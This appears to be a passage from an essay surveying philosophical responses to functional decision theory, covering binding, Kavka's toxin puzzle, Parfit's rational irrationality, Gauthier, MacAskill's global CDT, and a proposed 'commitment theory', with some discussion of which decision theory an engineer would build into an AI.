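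*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* and Bentham's Bulldog both argue that the appeal to fairness assumes what it should prove, because every theory does best by its own standard. CDT agents do best when measured by the utility their acts cause, and EDT agents do best when measured by the utility one would expect on learning of their acts. Bentham's Bulldog adds that EDT agents even do better as a group in the smoking lesion case, since they are less likely to smoke and smokers have worse health. This example is weaker than it looks, because EDT agents give up smoking whether or not they have the lesion. Unless the lesion also influences which theory people follow, EDT agents have it as often as everyone else and only miss out on the pleasure of smoking.

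### Carrying out a plan without deciding

When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers relied on evidential decision theory (EDT). Many agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning favoured taking one box even if both boxes were transparent. They were impressed that committing to one box would make it likely that the million was there.

In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne gave the name "binding" to a strong form of commitment. An agent who binds herself turns her later self into something like an automaton, which carries out the plan without weighing information and goals. One of their puzzles shows why this would be useful even where nobody predicts anything. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve, who will lose her place in the garden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other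 pieces, taking any given piece is better than leaving it, so she takes them all and loses her place. If she could bind herself to stop after a thousand pieces, she could eat those and stay in the garden.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that an ideally rational agent must be able to bind itself. Schwarz is somewhat sympathetic, and notes that binding would also let people make credible threats and promises, and would protect some kinds of agent from a series of choices that adds up to a sure loss. The philosopher Christopher Meacham compares the trio's conclusion to the claim that ideally rational agents must be able to randomise. He finds that claim clearly false, though Schwarz has defended it.

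Everyone agrees that an agent who knows that a predictor is about to make a forecast should bind herself to taking one box if she can. For Schwarz, this doesn't make one-boxing a rational decision. The rational decision was to bind herself, and once bound, she takes one box without deciding to. On this view, if a hitchhiker binds himself in the desert to pay his driver in the city, the payment is a result of that earlier choice and not a rational choice itself.

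This removes the simplest argument for paying late. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to something, it is rational to behave predictably as if one had. Schwarz agrees that committing can be rational, but denies that anything follows about an agent who faces the choice without having committed. She can still commit at that point, but the predictor has already made its forecast.

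The toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, separates planning from acting in another way. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects the intention, the billionaire pays by morning. The person doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. The offer excludes tricks such as hypnosis or a side bet that would make drinking worthwhile.

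Someone who foresees pouring the toxin away doesn't intend to drink it, so nobody can win the money by planning to pour it away afterwards. Kavka concluded that people can't form intentions at will, because an intention to do something must be based on reasons for doing it. The person knows at midnight that there will be no reason to drink by the afternoon, so they can't form the intention that would win the million. In Kavka's view, the benefit of having an intention isn't a reason to carry it out.

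An FDT agent would treat the scanner as a predictor. If her decision procedure outputs "pour it away" for the afternoon, she foresees this at midnight, so the scanner finds no intention to drink and she gets no money. She therefore drinks, and ends up ill for a day but richer than anyone who reasons as Kavka does. Unlike the person with legs, though, she was there at midnight and could make up her mind then.

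### Acting on a disposition one had good reason to acquire

Derek Parfit accepted that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, and he called this "rational irrationality". In *Reasons and Persons*, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats have no effect on him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational, even though he had an excellent reason to become someone who would do it.

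Parfit also described a case close to a mistaken blackmail letter. Two people who can't deceive each other share an island. One always carries out his threats, and has a bomb that would kill them both. The other has therefore become someone who ignores threats, and for a time this protects her. One day the man forgets that she ignores threats, and threatens to set off the bomb unless she gives him a coconut. She ignores him and they both die. Parfit thought she had good reason to acquire her disposition, but that refusing was still irrational, because she knew it would be disastrous for her and better for no one. On his view, someone who faces a late demand and never acquired a disposition to pay has even less reason to pay.

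David Gauthier took the opposite side in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that if a disposition is rational to have, the acts that express it are rational too. On his view, an agent who would do better as a reliable cooperator acts rationally in cooperating, even when cheating would benefit her more. He narrowed the principle in a 1994 paper, arguing that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it.

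Gauthier's later test separates the cases that FDT treats alike. The hitchhiker who pays is alive and $1,000 poorer, and without the plan he would be dead in the desert, so by this test he should pay. A blackmail victim who planned to refuse and has received a letter by mistake is about to lose $1,000,000, whereas without the plan she would have lost $1,000, so she should give in. The test supports the late payments that critics dislike and rejects the defiance that they also dislike. A drawback is that a good predictor will foresee that the victim will abandon her plan. The test also doesn't clearly apply to someone who never adopted a plan, such as the person with legs.

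Other philosophers try to cover agents who didn't bind themselves in time. According to Schwarz, Wolfgang Spohn recommends that everyone bind themselves now to take one box in any Newcomb problem, whether or not they expect to face one. Fred could have done this before Alice made her forecast about the dog-walking money, and the sleepers before they fell asleep. The advice comes too late for the person with legs, and for anyone else who hears it only after the forecast.

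Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory does not require the agent to have done anything beforehand. The agent chooses an act by asking whether agents who do well in that kind of situation are disposed to perform it. Meacham considers a theory on which agents do what they would have bound themselves to do. Schwarz places FDT in the same family and complains that Yudkowsky and Soares mention neither Fisher nor Gauthier's book. All these theories can recommend paying even when nothing binds the agent to do so.

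Fisher's version also shows how much the argument's second premise depends on the first. The people who do well are those who would cut off their legs if the relevant situation is being considered by the creator, but those who put the saw down if it is being alive with a saw in hand. Meacham's version relies on a commitment that the agent would have made, and the person with legs would have made it only from a standpoint before they existed. It isn't obvious why someone should keep a commitment that nobody made, from a position that nobody occupied, when keeping it would now harm them.

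### Judging acts and judging agents

MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares conflate the standard for judging an act with the procedure for choosing one. In chess, checkmate is the standard for winning, but a player who thinks about nothing else will play badly, so good players follow rules of thumb, such as keeping the queen back in the early moves. CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, as checkmate is for winning. When Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents get the most utility, they are mostly comparing procedures that an agent might run over a lifetime, and then judging acts by whether they conform to the best procedure. MacAskill concludes that FDT isn't the same kind of theory as CDT and EDT, though it is presented as better than them.

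He also doesn't think that FDT would win a contest between procedures. A father who feared that his daughter had a gene for cancer might hope that she followed EDT. A father who knew what was in the opaque box, when his daughter didn't, would hope that she followed CDT. People do better with simple habits than with any of the three theories, because nobody could carry out the calculations at every moment.

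MacAskill's own suggestion, global CDT, judges acts, characters, rules and habits all by their effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, if others can recognise cooperators or will meet them again. This describes the hitchhiker well. The right character to have in the desert is that of someone who will pay, although the payment this character leads to in the city is a wrong act.

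Global CDT still gives the person with legs no reason to cut them off. Becoming someone who would cut off their legs can't now help them to exist, so both the act and the character are wrong for them. Only someone who shaped them before the creator's forecast could have had a good causal reason to give them that character.

Both sides also ask what kind of agent an engineer should build. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to face predictors often, because programs are easier to copy and forecast than people, and because programmers act on their forecasts of what a system will do. MacAskill thinks the answer to "what should we code into an AI?" will be much messier than FDT, CDT or EDT, and will depend on particular facts about the world and on the machine's computing resources. Bentham's Bulldog regards what to build as a separate subject, and says people who care only about programming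 should stop presenting FDT as a better decision theory than the ones philosophers hold. Schwarz agrees that an engineer would care about lifetime utility, but adds that a wise engineer wouldn't build an FDT agent in a world hostile to such agents.

The designer's question doesn't avoid the dispute about timing, because the designer can face a late demand herself. Yudkowsky and Soares report that a CDT agent who could rewrite itself would stop using CDT for future dilemmas but keep using it in those already under way. Some causal decision theorists accept this, while Yudkowsky and Soares would not call a theory rational if it told its followers to abandon it. A CDT engineer at work on Tuesday would likewise build a machine that pays if a predictor studied it on Wednesday. But if a predictor financed her laboratory on Monday because it forecast that her machine would return most of the money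 and get nothing in exchange, the money is already in the bank on Tuesday, and she builds a machine that will keep it. An FDT engineer in her position builds one that will give it back.

Schwarz did find one design problem troubling, while discussing aircraft that follow the majority vote of several autopilots. He replaced the autopilots with three human pilots who vote on whether to fly on or land at the nearest airport. The pilots have the same data and know that they reason alike. If all is well, flying on seems plainly right. But one pilot's vote makes a difference only if the other two disagree, which would suggest that something is wrong with one of them, and in that case landing is safer. CDT therefore seems to recommend that each pilot vote to land, so a sound aircraft lands early. Schwarz found this perplexing at first sight, and noted that such a case is quite easy to set up. For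 the autopilots, he suggested that each should choose as if the others weren't there, and that the aircraft should land unless all three agreed to fly on.

### Pride and concern for others

An engineer can also change what an agent wants, which is the alternative Schwarz recommends for a world like ours. In his version of the twin case, two prisoners serve one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses. An agent who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own wants the lowest total. If her twin stays silent, the total is two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is ten whatever she does. So she stays silent. Similarly, Donald refuses to pay Stormy if he is proud enough to prefer bringing her down with him.

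Natural selection may have led people to resist blackmail and cooperate by giving them pride, anger and sympathy rather than a new theory of rational choice. Schwarz says that others have told this story well, and mentions Brian Skyrms's work on the evolution of social norms. When the commenter on Newcomb's Revenge claimed that everyday life is full of Newcomb-like problems, Schwarz answered that this may be true only of people who care about nothing but money, pleasure or years in prison. Real people also care about integrity, reputation and punishing unfair offers.

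Pride has to be strong to make a CDT agent refuse blackmail. In Mechanical Blackmail, where paying $1,000 saves her $1,000,000, she refuses only if the hurt to her pride would matter more to her than the $999,000 she would gain by paying. Pride may also make her refuse a blackmailer who threatens everybody, whom an FDT agent would pay. But a proud agent who refuses is doing what she most wants to do, whereas an FDT agent who refuses after a blackmailer's mistake is worse off by her own standards.

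James, the commenter who thought Procreation impossible, objected to this approach. He regards thought experiments as tests that programmers could run on a decision theory written as code. The theory passes if it produces the highest-scoring strategy. He argued that anyone who fixes a failure by changing the agent's goals gives up the distinction between goals and strategies, and with it any standard for comparing theories and any hope of a provably correct AI. Schwarz replied that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every test in his post.

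Applied to late demands, the approach distinguishes cases that FDT treats alike. A grateful CDT agent pays the driver in the city if ingratitude would trouble him more than losing $1,000. He still takes both transparent boxes. Schwarz acknowledges this but thinks it unimportant because such cases practically never arise. Gratitude and sympathy also give the person with legs no reason to pick up the saw, unless the being that made them would somehow be glad if they did.

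### Loyalty to a past self

A proposal from July 2026 tries to end the dispute by calling what FDT's defenders do "commitment theory". It suggests that they were never doing decision theory, which is about which choices are rational. They were working out which commitments an agent would benefit from having made, and so how people should force their future selves to be irrational.

The central idea is one general commitment to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The author recommends making it as soon as possible, before encountering any particular predictor, and thinks that anyone who makes it becomes an FDT agent for practical purposes. In the author's version of the hitchhiker case, the passenger stands at the cash machine and thinks that paying is obviously irrational, but he pays because he has become the kind of person who can't imagine doing otherwise.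 In a version of Bomb, the agent weeps, reaches for the safe box, and finds that she can't betray her past self. The author compares this to getting up early because one resolved to the night before, and leaves experience to show whether anyone could do the same with their life at stake.

This makes the FDT agent's behaviour much easier to understand. It is also the concession the critics wanted, and Schwarz and Parfit could agree with nearly all of it. Still, the agent in this version of Bomb reasons about what her commitment covers, is tempted, and holds firm, so she isn't an automaton. If she holds firm because disloyalty would be worse for her than burning, she is a CDT agent with an unusual sense of honour, much like Schwarz's proud victim. But if loyalty gives her a reason to act even though nothing she wants depends on it, that is a new kind of reason, which still needs a defence.

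The proposal also works better for some late demands than for others. A person who makes the general commitment today has an ordinary causal reason to do so, since future predictors may detect it. That reason doesn't apply to forecasts already made. The author answers that this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has yet modelled them closely enough to foresee whether they would make such a commitment. But the leg-cutting case stipulates a predictor that can foresee this, and the person with legs has no self from before the forecast to be loyal to.

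The author regards global CDT as less successful than commitment theory for a related reason. In the coin bet, a predictor rewards agents who would have paid after losing. Suppose the bet instead depends on a settled fact, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even. Someone who learns that the digit is unfavourable before forming any disposition about the bet has no causal reason to become a payer, since the favourable outcome was never possible. A commitment theorist still pays, because she does what it would have been good to commit to before she knew the digit.

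The author doesn't prefer this description of FDT, though, because it only postpones a metaphysical question. If burning in Bomb is correct in the sense that it maximises the agent's own utility, somebody must explain how it gets her more utility. The author thinks that any serious explanation will involve claims about controlling the past, about other realities, or about computations as abstract objects. Wei Dai has said that his first account of updateless decision theory stated its metaphysical assumptions explicitly. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, say that one can follow FDT without adopting any doctrine of free will or possible worlds, and they take no position on what kind of thing a computation is.

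Their neutrality is easy to maintain as long as FDT is a recipe for building agents who do well on average. It is harder to maintain when someone asks what they will gain by cutting off their legs. If every possible history is real, cutting may go with good fortune for people elsewhere who would otherwise not exist, but that gives the person a reason to cut only if they care about those people. If the person is an abstract computation that the creator also ran, then the computation's output settled whether the creator made anyone, but a particular body still loses its legs. Some philosophers hold that in a deterministic world people control parts of the past, because what they do now settles what was true all along. This view makes good sense of cooperating with an unseen twin, but less sense of cutting off one's legs.
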